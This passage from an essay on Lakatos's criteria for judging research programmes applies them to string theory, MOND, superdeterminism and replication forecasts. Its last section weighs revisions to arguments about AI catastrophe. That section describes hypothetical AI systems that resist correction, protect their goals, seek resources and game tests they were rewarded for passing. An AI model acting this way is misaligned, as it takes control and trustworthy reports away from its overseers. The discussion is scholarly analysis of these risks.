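However, they write in the same paper that nobody can divide string theory and its competitors into progressive and degenerating programmes, because there have been no empirical tests. These statements are hard to reconcile. Which is right depends on whether a lack of new predictions counts as a failure when nobody can carry out the tests. Branahl's "stagnant" category is for such cases. Neither statement implies that physicists should stop working on string theory. Lakatos's rule is to replace a degenerating programme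 with a progressive one, and loop quantum gravity, the main competitor, had no confirmed predictions either.

Nancy Cartwright and Roman Frigg had used a broader set of criteria in 2007. Johansson and Matsubara list nine:

- a large range of empirical applications
- successful novel predictions
- new technologies
- answers to perplexing problems
- consistency
- elegance
- explanatory power
- unifying power
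- truth

Cartwright and Frigg found that string theory had gained explanatory and unifying power, but thought this was not enough to call it progressive overall. Johansson and Matsubara objected to two of their criteria for progress, elegance and truth. They thought that elegance is a matter of taste, and that truth is the aim of science and so can't also be a sign of progress towards it. All four thought string theory deserved further work, though Johansson and Matsubara saw no good reason for it to receive most of the effort.

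The verdict on string theory could also depend on how novelty is defined. Physicists first used strings around 1970 to describe the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. A few years later they noticed that one of the strings' vibrations had the properties of a graviton, the particle that would carry gravity. Johansson and Matsubara compare this success to general relativity's explanation of Mercury's orbit. Because nobody had designed the theory to include gravity, the result would count as novel under part of Zahar's amendment. But the amendment also requires that no rival predicts the fact, and general relativity already accounted for gravity.

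Some of the evidence for the 2009 verdict has since become less secure. Alonso-Serrano and Jannes (2019), in *Conceptual challenges on the road to the multiverse*, describe growing interest in the idea that most of string theory's solutions are inconsistent and belong to a "swampland" that physicists should discard. This might leave only one solution, which would probably rule out a string theory multiverse. String theorists could then return to their original hope of deriving the constants, and Johansson and Matsubara's main example of degeneration would disappear. That would still be theoretical progress without a confirmed prediction, so later events have neither supported nor overturned the verdict.

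### Dark matter or a different law of gravity

The outer parts of spiral galaxies rotate faster than Newton's law of gravity predicts from their visible matter. Most physicists think the extra pull comes from dark matter, an unseen substance that would make up about 85 per cent of all matter. In 1983 the physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing the law of gravity instead. His theory, Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND), departs from Newton's only where gravity is extremely weak.

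The theory contains a new constant, a₀, of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, roughly 80 billion times weaker than gravity at the Earth's surface. Where Newton's law gives an acceleration g far below a₀, MOND gives √(g × a₀). For a star at distance r from a galaxy of mass M, g is GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant. A star moving in a circle at speed v has an acceleration of v²/r, so

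v²/r = √(GMa₀) / r, and therefore v⁴ = GMa₀.

The distance cancels, so the rotation speed should level off instead of decreasing towards the edge of the galaxy. If the visible matter has 100 billion times the mass of the Sun, the speed is about 200 kilometres per second.

Milgrom built MOND to make rotation speeds level off, so it earns little credit for that. But it also implies that a galaxy's mass should rise with the fourth power of its rotation speed, and that irregularities in the distribution of its light should match irregularities in its rotation. Astronomers have observed both patterns, which are surprising if most of the matter is invisible. In *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate*, Duerr and Wolf (2023) accept that MOND makes better predictions within galaxies than standard cosmology does.

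By Duerr and Wolf's account, the astrophysicist David Merritt used Lakatos's criteria in a 2020 book to argue that research on MOND is progressive, that standard cosmology is not, and that scientists should give up the standard theory. Duerr and Wolf use the same criteria to reach almost the opposite conclusion, in four steps:

1. It is unclear what the hard core is. The later theories share little except very general principles and the requirement that they reduce to MOND in the right conditions.
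2. The programme gives researchers hardly any guidance about what to try next, so they have proceeded by trial and error.
3. Physicists need a version of MOND that fits with relativity before they can apply it to the whole universe. These versions have made no confirmed novel predictions, and cosmological observations refuted the best known, called TeVeS.
4. Without the relativistic versions, the programme consists only of Milgrom's formula and some non-relativistic theories, which is too little to count as a research programme.

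The two sides mostly agree about the observations. Duerr and Wolf grant the successes with galaxies, and they report that Merritt admits the relativistic theories lack confirmed novel predictions. They also list several meanings of novelty and say they don't need to choose between them. Their disagreement with Merritt starts with whether the theories form one programme. If the theories do, the successes with galaxies belong to its record and can make up for a poor later period, but otherwise there is no programme for those successes to support.

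Duerr and Wolf also apply a strict version of the criteria, which requires every new theory in an empirically progressive programme to have at least some of its additional predictions confirmed. In 1968 Lakatos asked for confirmation only "intermittently". On that more lenient reading, the failure of the relativistic theories so far would not by itself make the programme degenerating.

They add that Merritt was wrong to use Lakatos's method, because it appraises programmes in retrospect and Lakatos would have considered MOND too young to judge. MOND was 40 years old when their paper appeared, so by this standard a programme can remain too young to judge for decades. The objection also counts against their own Lakatosian verdict, although they have other arguments against MOND, including one based on Schindler's definition of "ad hoc".

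Nobody has settled the dispute since. When Duerr and Wolf wrote, experiments had detected dark matter only through its gravity. A newer relativistic version of MOND fit the cosmological data that refuted TeVeS, but few physicists had tested it against other data.

### Measurement independence in quantum theory

Physicists can prepare pairs of particles whose measured properties remain correlated when they are far apart. In the 1960s John Bell derived a limit on how strong such correlations could be if hidden properties of the particles, called hidden variables, explained them in an ordinary way. Experiments exceed the limit. Kitajima (2025), in *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science*, sets out three assumptions behind a later version of it:

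- **Outcome independence:** given the hidden variables, the result of one measurement doesn't affect the probability of the other result.
- **Parameter independence:** given the hidden variables, the setting of one measuring device doesn't affect the result at the other.
- **Measurement independence:** the settings of the devices are not correlated with the hidden variables.

At least one of these assumptions must be false, but the experiments don't show which, which is Duhem's problem again. What Kitajima calls the nonfactorizable position keeps measurement independence and gives up one of the other two. Superdeterminism keeps both of those and gives up measurement independence, since on this view hidden variables going back to the Big Bang determine the settings. Each side therefore has in its hard core an assumption that the other places in its protective belt, where it can be revised.

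Kitajima judges the nonfactorizable position progressive. It encouraged physicists to treat the strange correlations as a resource, which led to quantum cryptography and to quantum teleportation, a way of transferring a particle's state to a distant particle. Superdeterminism has produced no testable predictions, and some physicists who built models of it admit the models are speculative. One series of experiments used light from quasars billions of light years away to choose the measurement settings. Any hidden influence on the settings would have had to begin billions of years ago, which makes superdeterminism harder to believe but can't exclude it.

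The verdict on superdeterminism's own record seems fair, but it is less clear that teleportation counts in favour of its rival. Kitajima argues that a correlation with the settings can't explain teleportation, because the procedure involves no choice between measurements. Yet he accepts that both positions aim to reproduce the predictions of quantum theory, and a superdeterminist model that reproduced them all would have to reproduce teleportation too. The nonfactorizable position deserves credit mainly for giving physicists the idea of teleportation, rather than for predicting something superdeterminism could not.

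Kitajima doesn't treat the verdict as final, because superdeterminists might still find a testable prediction. He also describes intermediate positions that keep superdeterminism's hard core but change its guidance for research. One is to treat the hidden variables as information held by an eavesdropper and ask how strongly they are correlated with the settings. Physicists can put a number on that correlation, which gives them something more definite to study.

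### Why the verdicts differ

| Judge and date | Programme | Criterion | Verdict | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urbach, 1974 | Environmental explanations of IQ differences | Lakatos's, in comparison with a rival | Degenerating | Counted against the verdict by 1987 |
| Cartwright and Frigg, 2007 | String theory | Nine kinds of progress | Progress in explanation and unification only | Undecided |
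| Johansson and Matsubara, 2009 | String theory | Lakatos's, among others | Degenerating, but with no progressive rival | Undecided |
| Merritt, 2020 | MOND | Lakatos's | Progressive | Undecided |
| Duerr and Wolf, 2023 | MOND | Lakatos's, among others | Not progressive, and perhaps not a programme | Undecided |
| Kitajima, 2025 | Superdeterminism | Lakatos's, among others | Doing worse than its rival | Too recent to tell |

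Only Urbach's verdict depended on new facts. The verdict on MOND depends mostly on which claims one places in the hard core. The verdict on string theory depends on how much explanation and unification count without new predictions, and on whether explaining gravity counts as novel if the theory was not designed to do so. In quantum theory, Kitajima states both hard cores clearly, and the open question is which side deserves credit for a prediction that both accept.

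Disagreements about definitions are easier to deal with in advance than missing facts. Merritt and his critics could have agreed on a hard core, a meaning of novelty and a required rate of success before looking at the record, but Urbach had no way to allow for gains he didn't know about.

Only one of the six verdicts, Urbach's, has faced a clear test, and it did badly. One result is weak evidence of how reliable such verdicts are, because even if four in five were right, a single tested verdict would be wrong one time in five. Mistaken verdicts of degeneration also tend to be discovered before correct ones are confirmed, just as successful searches for unseen planets end sooner than failed ones, so Urbach's case may make Lakatos's criteria look worse than they are.

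## What surveys and forecasting studies show about scientists' judgement

The record of working scientists' judgement is larger than that of philosophers' verdicts. Scientists have answered surveys about which hypotheses they accept, and since 2012 they have made thousands of dated forecasts about whether published results would hold up.

### Schindler's survey

Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, surveyed 492 scientists (214 natural and 278 social) and 86 philosophers of science. All had a doctorate or were studying for one. They answered two multiple-choice questions, one on what counts as better evidence for a theory and one on the use of ad hoc hypotheses. They also rated four features, besides being introduced to save a theory, that might mark a hypothesis as ad hoc. The table gives the percentage of each group that chose or agreed with each statement.

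| Statement | Natural scientists | Social scientists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New phenomena that a theory predicts are better evidence | 54.7 | 36.4 | 54.7 |
| New and known phenomena count the same | 33.6 | 42.5 | 32.6 |
| Known phenomena that a theory explains are better evidence | 11.7 | 21.1 | 12.8 |
| Scientists should never use ad hoc hypotheses | 26.2 | 24.6 | 18.6 |
| Scientists can use them in certain circumstances | 54.2 | 62.9 | 61.6 |
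| They are nothing to worry about | 19.6 | 12.5 | 19.8 |
| An ad hoc hypothesis has no independent support | 60.3 | 59.6 | 67.5 |
| It has many free parameters | 54.2 | 59.3 | 51.2 |
| It is not testable | 50.9 | 48.2 | 44.2 |
| It doesn't cohere well with what we know | 43.5 | 40.0 | 39.5 |

Scientists and philosophers largely agree about what "ad hoc" means. All three groups surveyed favoured defining it as a lack of independent support, which is also the most popular definition in the philosophical literature. Popper's idea that ad hoc hypotheses are untestable drew the most disagreement in every group. Lack of coherence, the feature closest to Schindler's own definition, drew the least agreement.

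The scientists agreed less about whether novel predictions should count for more than explanations of known facts. Just over half of the natural scientists thought they should, as Lakatos originally did. Most of the others thought the two count equally, so they could have given general relativity full credit in 1915 for explaining Mercury's orbit.

Respondents who would allow ad hoc hypotheses in some circumstances could describe those circumstances in writing. Scientists most often mentioned hypotheses that help to develop a new theory, are testable, have no alternative or are accepted only temporarily. The last condition raises Feyerabend's question of how long to wait. Sixteen scientists wrote that supporters should admit that the hypothesis is ad hoc, much as Lakatos required supporters of a degenerating programme to admit its failures.

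Schindler warns that the volunteers may be more interested in such questions than most scientists, and that scientists may not do what they say. There is some historical support for the second worry. Fresnel's wave theory correctly predicted a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow, but the French Academy's prize committee paid more attention to his explanation of patterns that physicists already knew.

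The survey also doesn't test whether people with these views can tell which rescues will succeed. Schindler's earlier paper on ad hoc hypotheses has a little evidence on this. Lorentz admitted in 1895 that his contraction hypothesis seemed far-fetched at first, and Michelson found it artificial, whereas there is no sign that astronomers ever thought the Neptune hypothesis ad hoc. Scientists seem to have judged both rescues well, but these are only two cases, and both are famous.

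### Forecasts of replications

In a replication, researchers repeat a published study with new data. They usually call it a success if they find a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. The economist Anna Dreber and colleagues asked researchers to forecast the outcomes of 44 psychology replications, first in a survey and then in a prediction market. Traders bought and sold contracts that paid one token if a finding replicated and nothing if it didn't, so a price of 0.7 meant roughly a 70 per cent chance of success.

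*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined 40 of these forecasts with those from three similar projects, for a total of 103 findings with an average of about 72 survey answers each. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) added 28 classic experiments, with 64 traders in one round and 50 in the next. The last column of the table shows how often someone would have been right by always guessing the more common outcome.

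| Findings | Number | Replicated | Market correct | Survey correct | Commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, Dreber's project | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| Social science in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| All four projects | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% | 51% |
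| Classic experiments, 2026 | 28 | 57% | 64% | 64% | 57% |

Over the first four projects, the markets did 22 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome overall. Someone who knew in advance which outcome was more common in each project would have scored 60 per cent. The results varied a lot between projects. In economics, the forecasters did no better than someone who predicted that every finding would replicate, and in the 2026 set they got only two more of the 28 findings right than such a person would have.

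The forecasters were also too optimistic. In the pooled data, the average market price implied that 63 per cent of findings would replicate, but only 49 per cent did. Of the 31 findings that traders collectively expected to fail, 28 failed, but so did 25 of the 72 that they expected to succeed. Pessimistic forecasts were much more reliable than optimistic ones, although some of the replications may have been too small to detect a real effect.

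Much of this success may come from the p-value in the original paper, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there is no real effect. Gordon and colleagues found that 74 per cent of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, against 28 per cent of those with a higher one. Someone who predicted success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right about 73 per cent of the time, the same as the markets.

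*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) makes a similar comparison using 29 replications. The markets opened at prices based only on p-values, which were right 76 per cent of the time. After trading, they were right 69 per cent of the time. The difference is only two findings, but there is no sign that the traders' knowledge helped. Experienced forecasters were not significantly more accurate than beginners. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, people without a psychology doctorate were right 59 per cent of the time, and 67 per cent when they knew how strong the original evidence was.

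The newest large study is part of SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts for 3,000 papers. One team used markets and paid surveys, and *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019) anticipated 500 forecasters for them. The other team asked small groups to discuss each claim before estimating the chance that it would replicate. When checked against 37 replications, the first team's forecasts were right 73 per cent of the time and the second team's 68 per cent.

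With only 37 replications, the first team's true accuracy could be from about 57 to 85 per cent. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that 49 per cent of 164 papers replicated across the whole programme. If the 37 were typical, predicting that every one would fail to replicate would have been right about 51 per cent of the time.

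Given one finding that replicated and one that didn't, both teams also did fairly well, rating the first higher about 76 per cent of the time. This measure is more useful because a good judge of rescues needs the same skill. Other SCORE results are less encouraging. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) found that predictions by people and machines typically had a correlation of only 0.23 with replicability, compared with 0.58 for the markets in Gordon's pooled data.

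Forecasting the results of new experiments seems harder. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes in the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's next-generation social science programme* reports little evidence that 39 participants could predict how tests of 22 new hypotheses would turn out. Judging a rescue may be more like this task, because when someone proposes an unseen planet, others have no earlier sighting of it to assess.

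### The faster-than-light neutrinos of 2011

Physicists' reactions to a claim in September 2011 show how they judged a rescue of special relativity before they knew whether it was right. The OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos sent from CERN had reached the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. Light takes 2.4 milliseconds to cover the 730 kilometres, so the neutrinos seemed to be faster by about one part in 40,000. Random error was very unlikely to explain the result, but a timing mistake could, and blaming one was a way to rescue the theory.

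OPERA offered no theory to explain why its neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light, and asked others to examine the result. Most physicists who commented expected a mistake. The neutrino physicist Chang Kee Jung told *Science* that he would bet his house that there was one, and he doubted that GPS and the electronics could be as precise as OPERA claimed. Jim Al-Khalili, a British physicist, promised to eat his boxer shorts on live television if the result was right. But theorists wrote dozens of papers within weeks, many about how neutrinos might travel faster than light.

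The doubters had evidence and theory to support them, not only loyalty to Einstein. In 1987 neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away arrived within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before it. This evidence was not decisive, because those neutrinos had far less energy than OPERA's and speed might depend on energy. Within a week or so of OPERA's announcement, Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that neutrinos faster than light should lose much of their energy on the way by producing pairs of particles. In October ICARUS, another experiment at Gran Sasso, reported no sign of such a loss.

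OPERA repeated its measurement in November with shorter pulses of neutrinos and got nearly the same answer. This ruled out one suspected error, but the team was still using the same timing system. In February 2012 the team disclosed that a fibre-optic cable carrying the GPS time signal had been badly connected, which made the neutrinos seem early. A clock fault had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. ICARUS timed the neutrinos independently in March and found no difference from the speed of light, and by June OPERA's corrected result agreed.

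Jung's suspicion of the timing was close to the truth. Other suggestions were more specific but wrong, such as a claim that the team had neglected the motion of the GPS satellites. It was much easier to see that there was probably a mistake than to identify it.

The episode is weak evidence that physicists can tell good rescues from bad ones, since someone who always defended relativity would also have been right. Astronomers had similar confidence in Newton when they wrongly blamed unseen matter for Mercury's orbit. But physicists in 2011 had independent evidence from the supernova, and a second experiment could check the result within months.

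### What carries over to rescues

The forecasting studies show that researchers' judgements can be informative before the outcome is known. They also suggest looking first at simple features that anyone can check. For a rescue, these might include how well scientists have established the anomaly and how thoroughly they have searched for the proposed cause. Gordon and colleagues measured the predictive value of p-values, but nobody has measured how well these features predict whether a rescue will succeed.

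The accuracy figures for replication forecasts don't apply to judgements about whether a rescue of a theory is fruitful. A replication usually takes months and has a defined outcome, whereas the anomaly in Mercury's orbit took 56 years to resolve. Replication forecasters also have only two outcomes to consider, but nobody listing possible explanations for the anomaly in 1859 could have included general relativity.

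Even if scientists predicted every replication result correctly, that would not fully show that they can judge rescues, because a replication tests whether an effect is real, while a rescue is meant to explain one. In 1882, Newcomb confirmed Mercury's anomalous motion with new data, but the data didn't show what caused it.

### A direct test

The economist Robin Hanson proposed markets on scientific questions long before anyone used them for replications. *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* identifies the main difficulty, which is that a single event rarely settles whether a hypothesis is true. It suggests betting on the outcome of a particular experiment, under rules that everyone accepts beforehand. A direct test of how well scientists judge rescues could work as follows:

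1. Choose the cases before anyone knows how they will end. Researchers could take a random sample of papers from certain journals that change an auxiliary hypothesis to remove an anomaly. Metaculus' *Transparent Replications* describes a similar procedure for psychology, in which the organisers pick recent papers at random and forecasters predict whether they will replicate.
2. Record each scientist's probabilities, with dates, when the rescue appears and every year afterwards.
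3. Agree on what would settle each case, by what date and who decides. The possible outcomes should include the disappearance of the anomaly, an explanation not yet on the list, and no resolution by the deadline.
4. Compare the forecasts with simple alternatives, such as giving every rescue the same probability.

The wording of the third step matters. Suppose someone had asked in September 1859 whether an observer would report seeing Le Verrier's planet within a year. Lescarbault's letter would have made the answer yes, although the planet didn't exist. It would have been better to ask whether two observers would independently report seeing the same object.

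Counting correct answers would also overrate a critic who gives every rescue no chance of success. If 10 rescues out of 100 succeed, that critic is right 90 times. A more careful judge gives a 30 per cent chance to 20 of the rescues, six of which succeed, and a 5 per cent chance to the other 80, four of which succeed. This judge also gets 90 right, because every forecast below 50 per cent counts as a prediction of failure.

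The Brier score distinguishes the careful judge from the critic. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. The critic scores 0.10, someone who gives every rescue a 10 per cent chance scores 0.09, and the careful judge scores 0.08. A judge who chose 20 rescues at random would have less than a 1 per cent chance of including six or more of the ten successes, so a test of this size could detect the careful judge's skill.

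The test would take a long time, since three of the five settled proposals of unseen bodies took more than 50 years to resolve. Forecasts of particular observations could be scored sooner, but a scientist could get those right and still be wrong about the rescue. Scoring only the cases that were settled early would also favour optimistic judges, because successes tend to be settled first.

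## Judging current revisions to arguments about AI risk

Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. They worked out most of this argument before the spread of language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of human writing. They have since changed several of the argument's assumptions. Critics suspect that the changes merely protect the argument from failed predictions, while defenders often reply that the critics misread the earlier versions. Much like astronomers judging the case for the proposed planet Vulcan in 1860, people judging these revisions don't yet know the outcome.

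### The core argument and its older assumptions

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2026) reduces the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. A more cautious version, which I treat as the hard core, is that capable systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend, and that this could be catastrophic.

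Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct a longer version from earlier writers:

1. It is hard to specify exactly what we want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat.
2. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep itself running, acquire resources and protect the goal from change.
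3. A system that can improve its own design may do so repeatedly and soon far surpass humans. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested this in 1965.
4. When people notice that the system is not doing what they meant, it resists correction.
5. By then it is too capable for them to regain control.

Many readers took the first step to mean that programmers would write down a goal and the system would follow it to the letter, and the third to mean a single sudden leap. Both readings are auxiliary hypotheses about how engineers would build such systems, and one can replace them and keep the core. But the verdict depends on what one counts as the core, as in the dispute over MOND. A critic who includes the difficulty of specifying goals will say that language models have already refuted part of the theory.

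### From misunderstood wishes to ignored ones

In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, should make MIRI more optimistic because it usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to ethical questions.

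Barnett divided the alignment problem into two parts. Developers need an explicit way to rank outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and they need a system whose goals match that ranking. He thought MIRI had called both parts hard, and that GPT-4 had nearly solved the first. He did not claim that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, replied that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements, and that he had always seen the difficulty as getting human values into the system's preferences.

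The older texts partly support both men. MIRI's 2017 research agenda says that a system clever enough to work out people's intentions must also be built to act on them. Nobody invented this claim to explain away GPT-4, and GPT-4's good answers don't refute it. However, Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", and one of Yudkowsky's colleagues admitted that neither of them had expected AI to handle language so well so early. MIRI was therefore wrong about the order of events, and one part of the problem now looks easier than it did.

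The revised argument implies that systems will be able to state a rule correctly and still break it when something else influences them more strongly. It is less clear what evidence would count against this. Vojtěch Kovařík, a researcher who broadly sides with MIRI, gave a good answer in the discussion of Barnett's essay. He granted that language models care about our preferences, but questioned whether powerful systems would do so robustly. He said he would change his mind if, for example, developers could make models that nobody can trick into breaking their rules, without adding filters to the inputs or outputs.

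Another commenter asked what people who say GPT-4 only predicts human preferences would expect to see if they were wrong. Unless they can answer, the claim that "it understands but doesn't care" fits any amount of good behaviour, much as Seeliger's dust could fit any brightness.

Barnett himself predicted that near-future systems would not fail dramatically at tasks like filling the cauldron. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he also predicts that AIs with goals unlike ours will mostly seek legal rights, work and trade instead of trying to overthrow institutions by force. This is a real rival to MIRI's view, because Barnett accepts that AIs may have unintended goals but denies that those goals lead to catastrophe.

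### From a sudden jump to fast but continuous progress

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took seriously the possibility of AI going from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or even minutes. The researcher Paul Christiano expected a more gradual change. In 2018 he proposed testing this by whether the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Nobody can apply that test until growth speeds up enormously, but he proposed it long before ChatGPT, so he deserves some credit if progress stays continuous.

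The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence over the course of 2027. This is very fast, but people can measure the stages along the way. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that a vaguer story would have been more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are valuable even when a particular one is unlikely, a view close to Popper's.

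In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed their own predictions and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. They had forecast a score of 85 per cent on a programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above their forecast of $18 billion. They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, including one that AI agents would struggle to gain widespread use.

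If AI progress continued at 65 per cent of the speed first predicted, the leap to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They published the change with their reasons, as Lakatos asked of people whose programme has had a setback. But the 65 per cent figure depends on giving each category of prediction equal weight. Counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84.

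Kokotajlo had made good forecasts before. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors, praises his 2021 forecast of the next five years but acknowledges some errors, such as predicting a wave of AI propaganda that didn't happen. Praise from a co-author is weak evidence, and people tend to remember the forecasters who succeeded. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's assessment is stronger evidence because they disagree with him about the risk. They call his technical predictions eerily accurate but say his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he has conceded.

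Other forecasts show that mistakes don't all favour one side. In an older forecast, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that AI algorithms improve by 30 per cent a year. A review quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the true figure at about 200 per cent. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from a 2024 essay that expected human-level AI by 2027. It finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade, and lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

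These scores test how fast AI improves, not whether it will pursue unintended goals. A person could accept all of *AI 2027*'s dates and still expect a good outcome. The scores may not even distinguish between competing views about speed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can forecast the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because one of them thinks the benchmarks measure something less important.

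The revision makes one prediction about danger that the older version did not. If progress is continuous, weaker systems should misbehave in smaller ways before any catastrophe, whereas a sudden leap might give no warning. A long run of increasingly capable systems without such incidents would count against the revised argument. A single unexpected leap would also refute it, but would give little reason to worry less about AI.

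### From programmed goals to goals acquired in training

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, explained that programmers can't just tell an AI to become friendly once it is clever enough, because somebody has to write that instruction in code, and the system will follow the code rather than what the programmer meant. By 2017, MIRI's agenda called it implausible to write out people's full intentions and proposed that systems learn them from data, as they learn to recognise cats.

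Developers today train a language model to predict text, then adjust it by rewarding some outputs and not others. The model acquires whatever tendencies earned the reward, rather than goals the developers wrote into it. *AI 2027* describes this process and asks whether a model that seems honest has only learned to be honest about things its evaluators can check.

On this version, a system's misbehaviour should reflect what its training rewarded. A system rewarded for passing tests should sometimes try to pass them in unintended ways, even when it knows people don't want this. The prediction would fail if developers rewarded test results more heavily and saw no increase in such behaviour. It would also be weakened if investigators kept tracing serious incidents to other causes, such as ambiguous instructions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*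 reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wants investigators to check whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. That would test the prediction directly, though METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

The argument also becomes harder to test in one respect when it replaces written goals with acquired ones, because anyone can read a goal in a program but nobody can yet reliably read one in a trained network. Yudkowsky sees this opacity as a huge reason for pessimism, but the usefulness of language models as only a small reason for hope. A critic objected that developers can inspect and change every number in a network, and someone else replied that having access to the numbers doesn't mean understanding them.

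### Revisions by sceptics

Sceptics have also changed auxiliary hypotheses after failed predictions. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023 language models could predict that the object would move. LeCun has since focused more on other limits, such as difficulty with planning and with learning from the physical world.

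His defence resembles MIRI's. He had long argued that text is a poor source of knowledge about the world, and the table was only an example. A model may also give the right answer without grasping what it describes. This may be true, but both defences move the claim from what a system can say to what is going on inside it. The revised claims become testable again only when someone names a new task or behaviour.

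Other predictions about capabilities came with a number or a date. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, about a list of difficult tasks. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* also includes Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, and rates it mostly false. Both men took a risk of being wrong that people avoid when they say only "soon" or "not soon".

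*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the investor Marc Andreessen's case against the argument itself as two objections. The first is that the claim that AI will destroy humanity is unfalsifiable. The second is that it assumes a machine able to destroy the world yet foolish enough to be derailed by a bug or by blind obedience to a rule. The second objection has some force against the story of the broom, but much less against a system that understands what people want and does something else.

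### AI as a normal technology

The most developed alternative is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor intend their thesis to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They expect AI's effects to be large but slow to arrive, because companies must build products, people must learn to use them, and organisations and laws must adapt.

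*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, says that many readers find the thesis "almost tautological". It also tells readers not to move towards the thesis because GPT-5 was disappointing, or away from it if a breakthrough is announced tomorrow. This advice is consistent with the thesis, which never included a claim that capabilities would stop improving. But it also means that most news about AI can't count against the thesis, and critics make the same complaint about the arguments of people who warn about AI risk.

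They do make some predictions that could fail:

- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections.
- It will not meaningfully outperform them at persuading others to act against their own interests.
- The world of 2027 will look much like the world of 2025.
- People can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and this doesn't seem particularly hard.

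The first is the easiest to score. The second is open to dispute, because persuading people to change their opinions or give to charity might not count as persuading them to act against their interests. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves, which in 2025 they thought was nowhere close. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about everything at once.

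*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that "normal" is an odd word for some of the future systems the normal-technology thesis allows for, because they sound close to human-level intelligence. The objection is partly about wording, but the wording matters if it leads readers to expect weaker systems than the thesis allows.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence so far is economic. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) contrasts their view with those of AI's boosters and of people who fear it will end human life. By Kapoor's account, Thompson accepts that ordinary growth, unemployment below 5 per cent and rising employment even in jobs that seemed vulnerable fit their view. Thompson disagrees with them about safety, because AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's economic effects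 and its safety are separate questions, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adapt.

### An unauthorised attack in July 2026

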